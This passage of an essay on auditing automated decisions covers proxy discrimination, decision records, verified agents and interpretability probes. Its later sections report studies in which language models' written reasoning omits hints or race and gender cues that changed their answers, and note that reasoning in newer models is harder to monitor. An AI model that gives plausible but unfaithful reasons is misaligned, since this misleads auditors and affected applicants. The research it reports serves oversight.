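| *Z*, *X* | (*X* xor *Z*) xor *Z*, which equals *X* | Yes | Preprocessing, since the program now computes *Y* |
| *X* | *X* | Yes | Dummy, since *Z* no longer affects the output |
| *X* | *X* | No | Independence, since account numbers reveal nothing about pregnancy |

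The last two rows describe the same program but give opposite verdicts, so no definition can satisfy all four properties.

Datta and colleagues respond by defining proxy use in terms of the program as written, and they restate the four properties to match. Under their definition, a program that computes (*X* xor *Z*) xor *Z* has proxy use, but a program that returns *X* does not. Both programs treat every customer identically, so an auditor with a complete table of inputs and outputs could not tell them apart.

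Keeping a definition based on behaviour means giving up one of the properties. Without preprocessing, an operator could avoid a finding of proxy use by making an inference inside its program instead of buying it from a data broker. Without the dummy property, an operator could change the verdict by adding a field that the program ignores. Without independence, a program could be found to use a proxy for an attribute about which it has no information. Explicit use is the easiest property to doubt, because the retailer in the first program needs to know about pregnancy only to decode *Y*, and its advertisements go to customers with odd account numbers whether or not they are pregnant.

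### If the effects cancel out, was the ground used?

Datta and colleagues look for evidence of use in how a program represents its calculation. By that test, the program computing (*X* xor *Z*) xor *Z* used pregnancy, although a critic could object that it did not, because the two effects cancel for every customer. Datta and colleagues accept that programs with identical behaviour can therefore get different verdicts, and regard this as a necessary consequence of their theorem.

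The critic is right about complete cancellation. A ground has to make a difference to the decision, and this retailer would not have treated any customer differently if only her pregnancy status had changed. Datta and colleagues describe their aim as making systems "simulate ignorance" of protected facts, which a system can do if its inferences don't affect its decisions. Their formal definition still flags the program because changing one appearance of *Z* without the other would change the output. The flag doesn't prove an improper ground, but an auditor should look more closely because a later edit that removed one *Z* would make the advertisements depend on pregnancy.

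The objection fails for the masked retailer because the effects cancel only in the totals. A customer who looks at advertisements gets one because the program infers that she is pregnant, and would not get one otherwise. The camouflage advertisements go to other people.

Tschantz discusses a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues that does excuse a model when effects cancel out. It considers the total effect of changing a feature, including the effects on other features that depend on it. Suppose residents of one district lose four points for their postcode in the invented lender's system, but low rents encourage them to stay longer, which earns them an average of four points for time at address. Their average score would not change, but a newcomer would lose four points and gain none. The theorem does not apply to this definition, which does not test for explicit use. An auditor would also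 need to know how applicants' features affect one another, and cannot learn this from the program.

Tschantz reported in 2022 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had a policy of challenging a practice that disadvantaged a group only if the overall selection results also differed between groups. Individual plaintiffs could still sue over one part of a selection process.

In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues found a mild example of the problem with totals in exam results for 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city had refused to promote anyone because too few minority candidates qualified, and a group of test-takers sued and won in the US Supreme Court. The overall promotion rule had a strength of 0.044 as a proxy for minority status, while the separate rules for lieutenants and captains scored 0.051 and 0.060. No minority candidate had qualified for lieutenant,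 so qualifying for that rank revealed that a candidate was not from a minority. The sample and the differences are small, but the association was stronger within each rank than in the overall figure.

### Searching the program for proxies

Datta and colleagues turned their definition into a search algorithm. It needs the program's text and a dataset that records each person's protected attribute.

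The algorithm first lists every expression in the program, including each input, test, branch and partial sum. If an expression appears in several places, the algorithm considers every combination of those places. It then runs each expression on the dataset, counts how often each result occurs with each value of the protected attribute, and calculates the strength of the association. To measure influence, it swaps in results from other people and counts how often the final output changes. It reports every expression that exceeds the thresholds for both strength and influence, along with where the expression occurs in the program.

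The masked retailer's program would produce these figures, among others:

| Expression | Strength | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| The product that the customer bought | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether it was vitamins or lotion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the customer looks at advertisements | 0 | 0.5 |
| The final decision | 0 | 0.5 |

With a strength threshold of 0.9, the algorithm would report only the question about vitamins or lotion.

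Comparing every pair of people would take too long on a large dataset. With 48,000 people there are about 2.3 billion pairs, but a random sample of about 18,500 is enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A search through many expressions will also turn up some that match the protected attribute by chance, so the researchers repeat the search on different parts of the data and check each result against records they had held back.

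Researchers tested the method on about 48,000 US census records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of tests, to predict who had a high income. They treated marital status as the protected attribute and left it out of the training data. The method identified the relationship status field as a strong proxy for marital status, since it recorded nearly the same thing in more detail.

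The obvious remedy was to delete that field and retrain the model. The new model had low overall association with marital status, but the algorithm found another proxy inside it, a test for people of one sex, aged 31 or under, with capital losses of no more than $1,882.50. The researchers describe this proxy as relatively strong, with thresholds of 0.1 for both strength and influence. When a test and an attribute each divide people evenly, a strength of 0.1 means that the test predicts the attribute correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting a suspect field therefore doesn't guarantee that the retrained model will be free of proxies.

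Datta and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds every expression that meets their definition. To test this, they trained one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol consumption, then inserted the alcohol tree at random points in the grades tree. The algorithm found the inserted tree every time.

Because the algorithm locates the proxy within the program, an operator can repair the program without training a new model. The repair method replaces part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. In the experiments with planted proxies, the proportion of predictions that changed rose with the proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

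### How much depends on the code and the data

A definition based on the program's text also makes the verdict depend on how someone wrote it. Suppose the masked retailer replaced its series of questions with a list of four combinations that qualify for an advertisement:

- vitamins, and looks at advertisements
- lotion, and looks at advertisements
- alcohol, and doesn't look
- camping gear, and doesn't look

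Every customer would get the same result as before, but no expression in the program would predict pregnancy perfectly. The highest strength would be 0.5, for the product itself, the same as the highest in the innocent retailer's program. An auditor with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the original program but not the rewritten one.

The algorithm can recognise some rewritten programs. It ignores the order of terms in a sum and changes of label, such as recording pregnancy as 0 instead of 1. But Datta and colleagues assume that the operator gives accurate information and doesn't try to evade detection. In the companion paper, they acknowledge that an intentional adversary can defeat their way of dividing up a program. The method is therefore more dependable for finding proxies that a model has learned by accident in training, although the masked retailer illustrates the definition well.

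The data can mislead an auditor too. Operators often don't record protected attributes, so the auditor may have to infer them. Datta and colleagues defend this because the auditor's purpose differs from the operator's, and they compare it to recording minority membership for affirmative action. Associations also vary from place to place. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that uses a feature unrelated to a protected attribute worldwide. The feature is strongly related to that attribute in the United States, unrelated in the state of Georgia, and strongly related in Atlanta. If the auditor's dataset misses an association that exists among real applicants, the algorithm reports nothing and nobody reviews the step.

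Large models are also harder to check because they contain many more expressions. A points system that adds up four items, like the invented lender's, has 15 possible single items and partial sums, while a system with 20 items has 1,048,575. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents an efficient way to search models that add up weighted inputs, by turning the search into a standard type of optimisation problem. The method can also allow for an input that the operator has a legitimate business need to use.

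Neural networks are even harder to audit because they can spread a concept across many units that each have little influence. The original algorithm can find a proxy made up of several terms in one sum, but it can miss many different expressions that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues note that a deep neural network would also be prohibitively large if written out in their programming language. Auditors need other ways to measure what happens inside these networks.

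### Finding a use and judging it

The algorithm cannot determine whether a use is proper, so Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to people. Their theory represents these people as a "normative judgment oracle" that accepts or rejects each suspected use. In a company, a compliance team with expertise in law, ethics and technology would make these judgments. The researchers made them themselves in several experiments.

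| Data | Protected attribute | Proxy in the model | The researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 survey of Indonesian women, to target contraceptive advertising | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
| About 700 Portuguese students, to predict poor grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Appropriate |
| About 10,000 families, to target credit card advertising at people with student loans | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
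| The same families, to target people who already have credit cards | Health | Income of $33,315 or less | Justifiable |
| 125 Japanese credit applicants | Gender | Being jobless | Possibly justified by business need |

The student example shows why the exact step matters. The algorithm first reported a test that combined little studying with a father who had below-average education, but study time alone had more influence and was almost as closely associated with alcohol use. The researchers accepted the use of study time because studying plainly affects grades. They would have been more concerned if the father's education alone had been the proxy, since the model would have been inferring a student's behaviour from family background.

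The Japanese data came with an expert's rules for granting credit. One rule rejected jobless, unmarried women, and a comment in the file called it discriminatory. Datta and colleagues removed gender from the data, trained their own model, and found that joblessness was a stronger proxy for gender (0.020) than the model's final decision was (0.005). They suggested that a lender could still defend using joblessness because it bears on an applicant's ability to repay.

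A very strong proxy can also have an obvious legitimate use. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant, which is associated with race. A model that uses the test to predict sickle cell anaemia may meet the formal definition of proxy use, but he finds it odd to call this discrimination, because the variant has far more to do with the disease than race does.

Choosing the thresholds also requires judgement. Lower thresholds catch more proxies but give the reviewers more harmless cases to examine, and repairing more of the model can reduce its accuracy. Datta and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that have the highest strength and influence.

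## Where reasons can be observed in a decision system

The proxy search examines one program, but an operator's decision usually involves several programs and often a person too. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, makes this point about social media platforms, where automated systems often consist of many subsystems and "the algorithm" has no clear boundary. Leerssen therefore favours examining the inputs, the results and the people who intervene, as well as the algorithm itself. An auditor of the invented lender can choose among observability points, the places in a decision system where a record or measurement can show what the decision was based on.

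### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the invented lender's points table is only one part of a longer process. The applicant fills in the form and uploads letters about her debts. A program turns her answers into the values the model needs, for instance by replacing her postcode with the default rate among past borrowers in that district. A search program selects five passages from her letters, and a language model uses them to correct the debts figure. The points table then gives her 55 points, five short of the pass mark. A business rule, an instruction staff wrote by hand, sends everyone with 55 to 59 points to a loan officer, who may approve the loan anyway. The officer upholds the refusal, and the lender sends the applicant a notice.

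The table also includes the training objective, which the lender chose long before she applied.

| Observability point | What a record there reveals | What it misses | Which secret it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Her answers, her letters and any data the lender bought about her | Whether the system used them | The lender's data suppliers, and her personal data |
| Features computed | The values the model received, such as the district's default rate | How much each value counted | The lender's methods for turning answers into predictors |
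| Documents retrieved | The passages the language model received | Whether a passage changed anything, and what the search left out | Search settings and private letters |
| Training objective | What the model learned to predict, such as a default within a year | Which patterns it learned | What the lender regards as a good customer |
| Score | Her points for each answer and the total | Why an answer earns those points | Part of the points table |
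| Threshold | The pass mark on that day | How she came to have 55 points | How much risk the lender accepts |
| Business rules | Which rules applied to her, and in which version | Habits that staff never wrote down | Fraud checks that applicants could learn to avoid |
| Human override | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they changed | What the officer was thinking | Internal guidance to staff |
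| Notice to the applicant | The reason the lender gave her | Whether that reason made a difference | None, since she already has it |

No single row shows the reason for the refusal. To show that the postcode made the difference, an auditor needs the default rate the model received, the points assigned to that rate and that day's pass mark. The auditor also has to check that no business rule would have refused the applicant anyway.

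The training objective determines what a score means. If the invented lender had trained its model to predict profit instead of default, an applicant could lose points because people like her repay early and pay little interest. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) recommends recording which stand-ins the developers chose for what they wanted to measure, and why. Its example is a school system that uses average grades to measure a student's success.

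*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* takes its approach from English administrative law. Courts that review an official's decision mostly ask how the official reached it rather than whether it was right. The official must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. According to the paper, a reviewer can check much of this for an automated decision without understanding the model's workings, by examining the factors its designers selected, the training data, the data entered for the case and the outputs on which a person relied. This works well for checking the accuracy of an income figure but less well for checking relevance because, as the paper acknowledges, a permitted factor can act inside the model as a proxy for one that should be ignored.

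The amount of secret information an audit exposes also depends on how many decisions it covers. An auditor investigating a single refusal needs only one applicant's points, which reveal four entries in the lender's points table, while one checking a whole year's decisions needs itemised records for every applicant, which would be enough to rebuild nearly all of the table.

### Finding the part that decided

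An auditor who can test only the whole system cannot separate these steps. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot see which subsystems a system contains. Such an auditor cannot, for example, study an input or output filter apart from the model. Engineers routinely examine components one by one to trace a fault to its source and repair it there.

If the auditor changes the applicant's postcode and the refusal becomes an approval, the cause may be the points table, a fraud rule that refuses everyone from certain postcodes, or a loan officer who distrusts a particular district. The lender would fix the first by retraining the model, the second by deleting the rule, and the third by retraining or replacing the officer. The legal assessment could differ too, if the law allows a lender to use an address to prevent fraud but not to predict repayment.

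One part of the system can also hide the effect of another. The invented lender's model might mark down applicants from a poor district by a few points, leaving many of them just below the pass mark, while the loan officer approves nearly all of those cases. Tests of the whole system would then find little difference between that district and the rest. If the lender replaced the officer with a program that upheld every refusal, the difference would appear at once, even though the model had not changed.

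### What makes a record useful

A record can show the basis of a decision only if it lies on the causal path, meaning that changing the recorded value could have changed the decision. The hypothetical lender's notice fails this test because the lender writes it after the refusal. A copy of the application in the marketing department's files also fails if the model read its data from somewhere else. If the programs are available, an auditor can check a record by changing its value and rerunning the later steps. A language model's written reasoning needs the same kind of check because the model may not have relied on that reasoning to reach its decision.

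The lender also has to make the record at the time of the decision. Suppose the default rate in the applicant's district falls over the winter, and the points for her postcode rise from 4 to 7. If the lender recalculated her score in the spring, it would get 58, not the 55 on which it refused her. Manuals and specifications cannot replace this record, because daily practice tends to differ from them. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* therefore calls it essential to record what actually occurs, and suggests adding time stamps, version numbers and notes of anything exceptional.

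For an audit of one decision, a record is complete if a third party could run the recorded values through the same version of each program and get the same result. It must also cover the human steps, such as what the loan officer saw on the screen. An incomplete record can lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the system. But recording everything would create new privacy risks, need vast storage and leave reviewers with more material than they could use. Completeness therefore depends on the question. An auditor asking why the lender refused one applicant needs her default rate and points, but not the server's temperature.

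Finally, nobody should be able to alter the record without detection. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a product for this purpose, developed at the company where they work. It computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the content, and organises the results by the logging and oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. A hash protects against tampering by the operator only if someone else holds a copy of it, because otherwise the operator could edit a record and replace its hash. A hash also cannot reveal that a record was false from the start, and proving that a record came from the model in use requires further cryptographic work.

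### What the search left out

Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a language model receives them as input before writing its answer. The passages can change from one request to the next, so an auditor who examines only the model will not know what information it received.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a record of this step should contain the request, the retrieved text, the template that combines them and the model's settings. The record should also identify the source documents, their similarity scores and the filter that determined which documents could be searched. It should include the version of the embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that the search can compare meanings. Replacing this model makes earlier similarity scores useless for comparison.

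*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that ordinary commercial products from four vendors already provide logs of the documents retrieved, the content passed to the model and the sources cited in the answer. But someone could alter these logs without leaving a trace, and nobody independently verifies the citations, which the language model generates itself.

A citation is weak evidence that the cited passage was a reason for the answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) distinguish the documents a search retrieved, those the answer cites and those that affected the answer. They measured a passage's effect by removing it, rerunning the model, and counting changes in the wording and citations. In their worked example, a small language model received ten passages and had to say whether two film directors had the same nationality. One passage it cited had little effect, while seven it did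 not cite changed the output.

This is a single example, because the researchers switched off the removal test for their full run of 7,405 questions to save computing time. Their method sets the threshold for influence at or near the median score, so it will usually label about half of the passages influential, however small their effects. A passage can also count as influential when removing it changes the wording of an answer but not the verdict. An auditor of a loan decision would want a stricter test, in which removing the passage turns a refusal into an approval.

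Removing passages one by one can only test the passages that the model received. Suppose the invented lender's applicant uploaded a letter confirming that she has paid off a car loan. The search program ranks the passage about the loan sixth and passes on only the top five, so the language model leaves her debts figure unchanged. She gets 18 points for debts, but the correct figure would have earned her 24 and raised her total to 61. The lender would refuse her because of a debt she no longer had, and a log of the five passages would look unremarkable.

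Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, proposes a right to audit what the paper calls negative provenance, the record of what a system found and then left out. For each important output, the system would automatically attach a bundle of evidence with separate lists of:

- the material that reached the model
- the candidates that the search found but the ranking excluded
- the passages that the system cut off for lack of space

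Each exclusion would carry a standard reason code, such as "redundant", "too old" or "too long". The operator would also keep the query, the version of the document collection and the cut-off scores. Niu suggests a similar bundle for welfare and fraud systems, listing which data sources and personal details went into a case file and which the system dropped or gave less weight. In the invented lender's case, the bundle would show the letter in sixth place, just below the cut-off.

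The proposal suits settings with trade secrets because it does not require access to the model's internals. The operator need not disclose the excluded documents in full either, since a few details about each, such as date, type and similarity score, may be enough. With many bundles, an auditor could check whether the search regularly drops a particular kind of evidence, such as letters confirming repayment.

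Niu does not test the idea, and the exclusions would not include a document that the search never found. If the applicant had uploaded a photograph of the letter and the program could not read it, the bundle would contain no sign of it. The auditor would have to compare the bundle with an earlier record in the system, the list of everything the applicant uploaded. Reason codes also need checking, because an operator could label almost any omission "redundant".

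### A decision record and an ordinary log

Software systems usually log events, such as which program ran and when. In *Brain API* (2026), Chernov argues that auditors also need a record of decisions, including the options the system considered and the reasons it rejected some of them. Brain API is Chernov's design for a software layer that receives a goal, such as preparing a report on some data, and chooses a way to achieve it that complies with rules, such as those on cost and where the data may go.

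Chernov compared its records with the log of an admission controller, a program that checks one proposed item against a rule and admits or rejects it. The rules came from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Ten of the rules came with both an acceptable and an unacceptable example, and these were the two options in each decision. Chernov then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from the record alone, without seeing the rules or rerunning the software.

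| Auditor's question | Answer in the decision record? | Answer in the admission log? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

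The decision record contained answers to all six questions, while the log contained answers to two. The comparison covers only ten decisions, and Chernov, the paper's sole author, designed the better-performing system and chose the questions. Several questions concern alternatives, which an admission controller doesn't have access to because it receives one proposal at a time. Chernov acknowledges this, and credits the log with the explanations that real admission controllers give for their rejections.

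On the last question, Chernov could derive the choice again from the record for all ten decisions by taking the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules. This check would expose a record whose conclusion did not follow from its contents, but not one whose contents were false, because it relies on the rankings and rule results that the system wrote down. The prototype's records also omitted some information that the design calls for, including the circumstances at the time of the decision. Chernov recommends storage that allows additions but no changes, with cryptographic protection against tampering, but leaves a full security analysis to future work.

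A lender that approves or refuses one application is closer to the admission controller than to Brain API, although the questions about alternatives would matter if the lender could have offered a smaller loan. The invented lender might record its refusal as "score 55, pass mark 60". That would answer the question about why the system rejected the applicant but leave out the postcode. A record of how a system applied its rules can identify the grounds for a decision only if it also breaks down the score used to reach it.

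### Programs with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions

Engineers can also build a system's reasons into its program from the start. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explain why regulators may want this. A self-driving car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Its speed alone would not reveal which reason it had. According to the paper, German law forbade speeding even in life-threatening situations, so avoiding a crash would not necessarily be an acceptable reason.

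A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that keeps these reasons in separate, readable lists. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing. The terms describe data in the program and don't imply that it has a mind. The programmer also writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a series of actions. When something triggers a plan and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent can carry out the actions.

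Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use such an agent only to decide what to do. A separate control system makes continuous adjustments, such as steering or firing a thruster. A component between them converts measurements into statements the agent can use. For example, a satellite's control system may work with a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent needs to know only whether a thruster is broken.

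One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a survivor. It moves around a grid and can detect a person only in its own square. If it has the goal of leaving and does not believe anyone is in its square, it marks the square as empty and goes to one it has not checked. It may leave once it believes that it has found the person or that the whole area is empty. Anyone who can read the programming language can see these conditions in the code.

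### Checking every run

To verify the agent, Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system. Many model checkers examine a simplified description of the system, but theirs runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the program reads sensor data, the checker tests both the case where the robot detects a person and the case where it does not. It saves the program's state, follows one case to the end, then returns to the saved state and follows the other. The search can finish because the program has a finite number of states.

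One property that they verified is that if the searching robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. In their logic, this becomes

□(*B*ₛ can_leave ⇒ (*B*ₛ found ∨ *B*ₛ area_empty))

The square means "at every moment", *B*ₛ means "the searching robot believes", the arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". If any run broke the rule, the checker would find it.

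Unlike the black-box tests that Torabi Dashti and Basin analysed, the model checker can show that the agent's program obeys a prohibition, because it has the code and can examine every run. However, checking a real program usually takes much longer than checking a simplified model. The researchers verified another property, which involves visiting every square, on a grid of only three by three squares.

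An auditor could ask the invented lender for a similar proof. If the lender used an agent to make its decisions, the property might be that the agent intends to refuse an applicant only if it believes that her debts are too high or her income is too low:

□(*I* refuse ⇒ (*B* debts_high ∨ *B* income_low))

Here *I* means "the agent intends to". This property can hold even when refusals depend on more than debt. Suppose one of the agent's plans refuses people who have high debts and live in a poor district, while people with the same debts elsewhere get loans. Every refused applicant would have high debts, so the property would hold, even though some of them would have received loans if they had lived elsewhere.

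To rule this out, an auditor has to compare two runs that differ only in the district, but each formula in this logic describes one run at a time. The auditor could also read the plans of this kind of agent and look for any condition that mentions the district. That is much easier than searching a large neural network, but it requires the lender to show the auditor the code.

### Explanations from the same program that decides

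*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which an agent of this kind also supplies its own explanations. All information in the system goes to a central unit, which contains the agent and an explainer. Other parts may exchange data directly only if the central unit receives a copy at the same time. The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from it and the plans those beliefs triggered, so when someone asks about a decision, it has a record taken from the process that produced the decision.

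One example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the explainer can report the obstacle and the rule against collisions, and attach a picture so the operator can check whether the obstacle was real.

An inspector could also ask why the robot can't go to a certain place. The explainer would have the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and might report that the place is too close to a storage drum. An auditor could similarly ask what prevents a lender's agent from approving a particular application. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, and noted that evaluating instructions this way would probably require changes to existing agent software.

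### When the beliefs come from a learned model

A proof about an agent's choices takes its beliefs as given, as Dennis and colleagues make explicit. They replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the agent never believes something bad happens. To prove that the rescue robot will actually find the person, they had to add three assumptions: that it believes it can see a person exactly when one is in its square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still.

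The assumption about the sensors is hard to defend if the robot recognises people with a neural network trained on images. If the network overlooks a buried person 2% of the time and the robot checks each square once, then in 2% of its missions it will leave someone behind, believing the area is empty. The proof that it leaves only when it believes the search is over will still be correct. Engineers would have to measure the network's error rate separately, and a rate from tests on one kind of rubble may not apply to another.

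Learned beliefs further complicate an audit of reasons, because a belief can be accurate and still rest on improper grounds. Luckcuck and colleagues restrict neural networks to narrow tasks such as classifying images and leave the main decisions to the agent, which makes those decisions easier to verify. But suppose the invented lender's agent refuses applicants it believes are high-risk, and this belief comes from the old points table. The agent's plans don't mention postcodes, so an auditor could read every plan and a model checker could examine every run without finding anything wrong. The applicant would still have been refused the loan because of her postcode, which helped produce the belief.

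Storing the evidence behind each belief helps when a person can judge that evidence directly. An operator can see from the robot's picture whether there is an obstacle, but a loan officer cannot tell from the applicant's four answers which of them made the model classify the applicant as high-risk. If the model is a points table, an auditor can find out by adding up the points. Auditing a neural network requires studying the values it computes between the answers and the belief.

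## Reading reasons from inside a learned model

Suppose the invented lender replaces its points table with a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The network reads the application and the letters, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, and approves or refuses the loan. An auditor can no longer add up points, but can study the written reasoning and the network's activations. These are the thousands of numbers each layer computes for every word or word fragment.

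### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Written reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that influenced the output. A sensible argument about an applicant's debts is unfaithful if the decision depended on her postcode and the argument never mentions it. Nobody can look up these factors in a large network, so researchers introduce one that influences the output and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

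Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the answer switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
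4. For these cases only, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledged hints divided by the number of hints that changed an answer. The first three steps form a paired test, which an auditor with black-box access could run. The fourth step compares the factor that changed the answer with the factors mentioned in the text.

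In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that when a hint influenced a model's answer, the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings where following a hint earned a higher score. The models learned to follow the hints, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

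Young found higher rates. The main judge found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size. They depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the judge.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, keyword search first |
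|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this option as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of those cases the main judge did not find that it relied on the professor's opinion. An auditor of reasons needs the judge's stricter test, because a text can mention a factor without indicating that it affected the decision.

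Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A high rate on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that the invented lender's model would mention a postcode.

Models also often acknowledge the hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, although some final answers may be too short to include reasons. Either way, an auditor who sees only the final answer will miss much of the available evidence.

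The newest models may provide less of this evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

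### Biased decisions with neutral explanations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found unfaithful reasoning in a task less artificial than exams with hints. They had language models decide whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, a task employers already give such models. They took just over 110 real résumés and varied the names and pronouns to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

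These instructions worked with simple prompts. The gap between the interview rates of Black and white candidates was about two percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and less than two for the other three open-weight models. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral's gap rose to 11 points.

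Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of six to nine points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

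The researchers searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, first with keywords and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning mode on, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

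One of these résumés described a long IT career in the military. When it carried the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and described the skills as transferable in its reasoning. When the same résumé carried the name Todd Baker, the model rejected it and cited a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both explanations give job-related reasons, so an auditor who read only one would have no cause for suspicion.

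Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems that a model can solve only by working through them in writing. In résumé screening, a model can easily produce plausible reasons for either decision. Lending is probably closer to résumé screening, since most applications contain grounds for both approval and refusal.

### Finding information with a probe

If the written reasoning leaves out a factor, an auditor with white-box access can look for it in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, like those that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies, though it can be as simple as a weighted sum. To find out whether the invented lender's network represents an applicant's gender, the auditor would first collect applications from people whose gender is known. The auditor would run each one through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a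 formula such as

estimated chance that the applicant is a woman = *F*(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *c*)

The *h* values are the activations, and *F* converts the total into a probability. A computer adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until the estimates match the known answers as closely as possible. The auditor then tests the formula on applications not used in the fitting, because a formula with thousands of weights can memorise its examples.

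Suppose the probe classifies 95% of the new applications correctly. This proves that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the network used it to decide. A network that reads a letter signed "Maria" may represent her gender because that helps it predict pronouns, and this information could have no effect on the loan decision. The probe might also have picked up something else, such as income, if the women in the sample earned less than the men.

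A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may hold the information at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Information is a reason for a decision only if it affects that decision, so the auditor must change the information inside the network and see whether the decision changes.

### Changing the activations

To make such a change, the auditor must first find the pattern of activations that represents the attribute. A common method is to average the network's activations over inputs about women, do the same for men, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, called a direction, that describes how the activations tend to differ between the groups. The auditor can then measure where any applicant's activations fall along that direction.

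Suppose the men average 2 on this scale in the invented lender's network, the women average 6, and the refused applicant is at 5.5. The midpoint is 4, so the auditor subtracts 1.5 units along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. As a formula, the edit is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

where *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to a length of one, *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. The network then completes its calculation from the edited activation. If it now approves the loan, whatever lies along that direction made a difference to the refusal. The logic is the same as in the influence measure for simple programs, which swaps the result of one step and reruns the rest.

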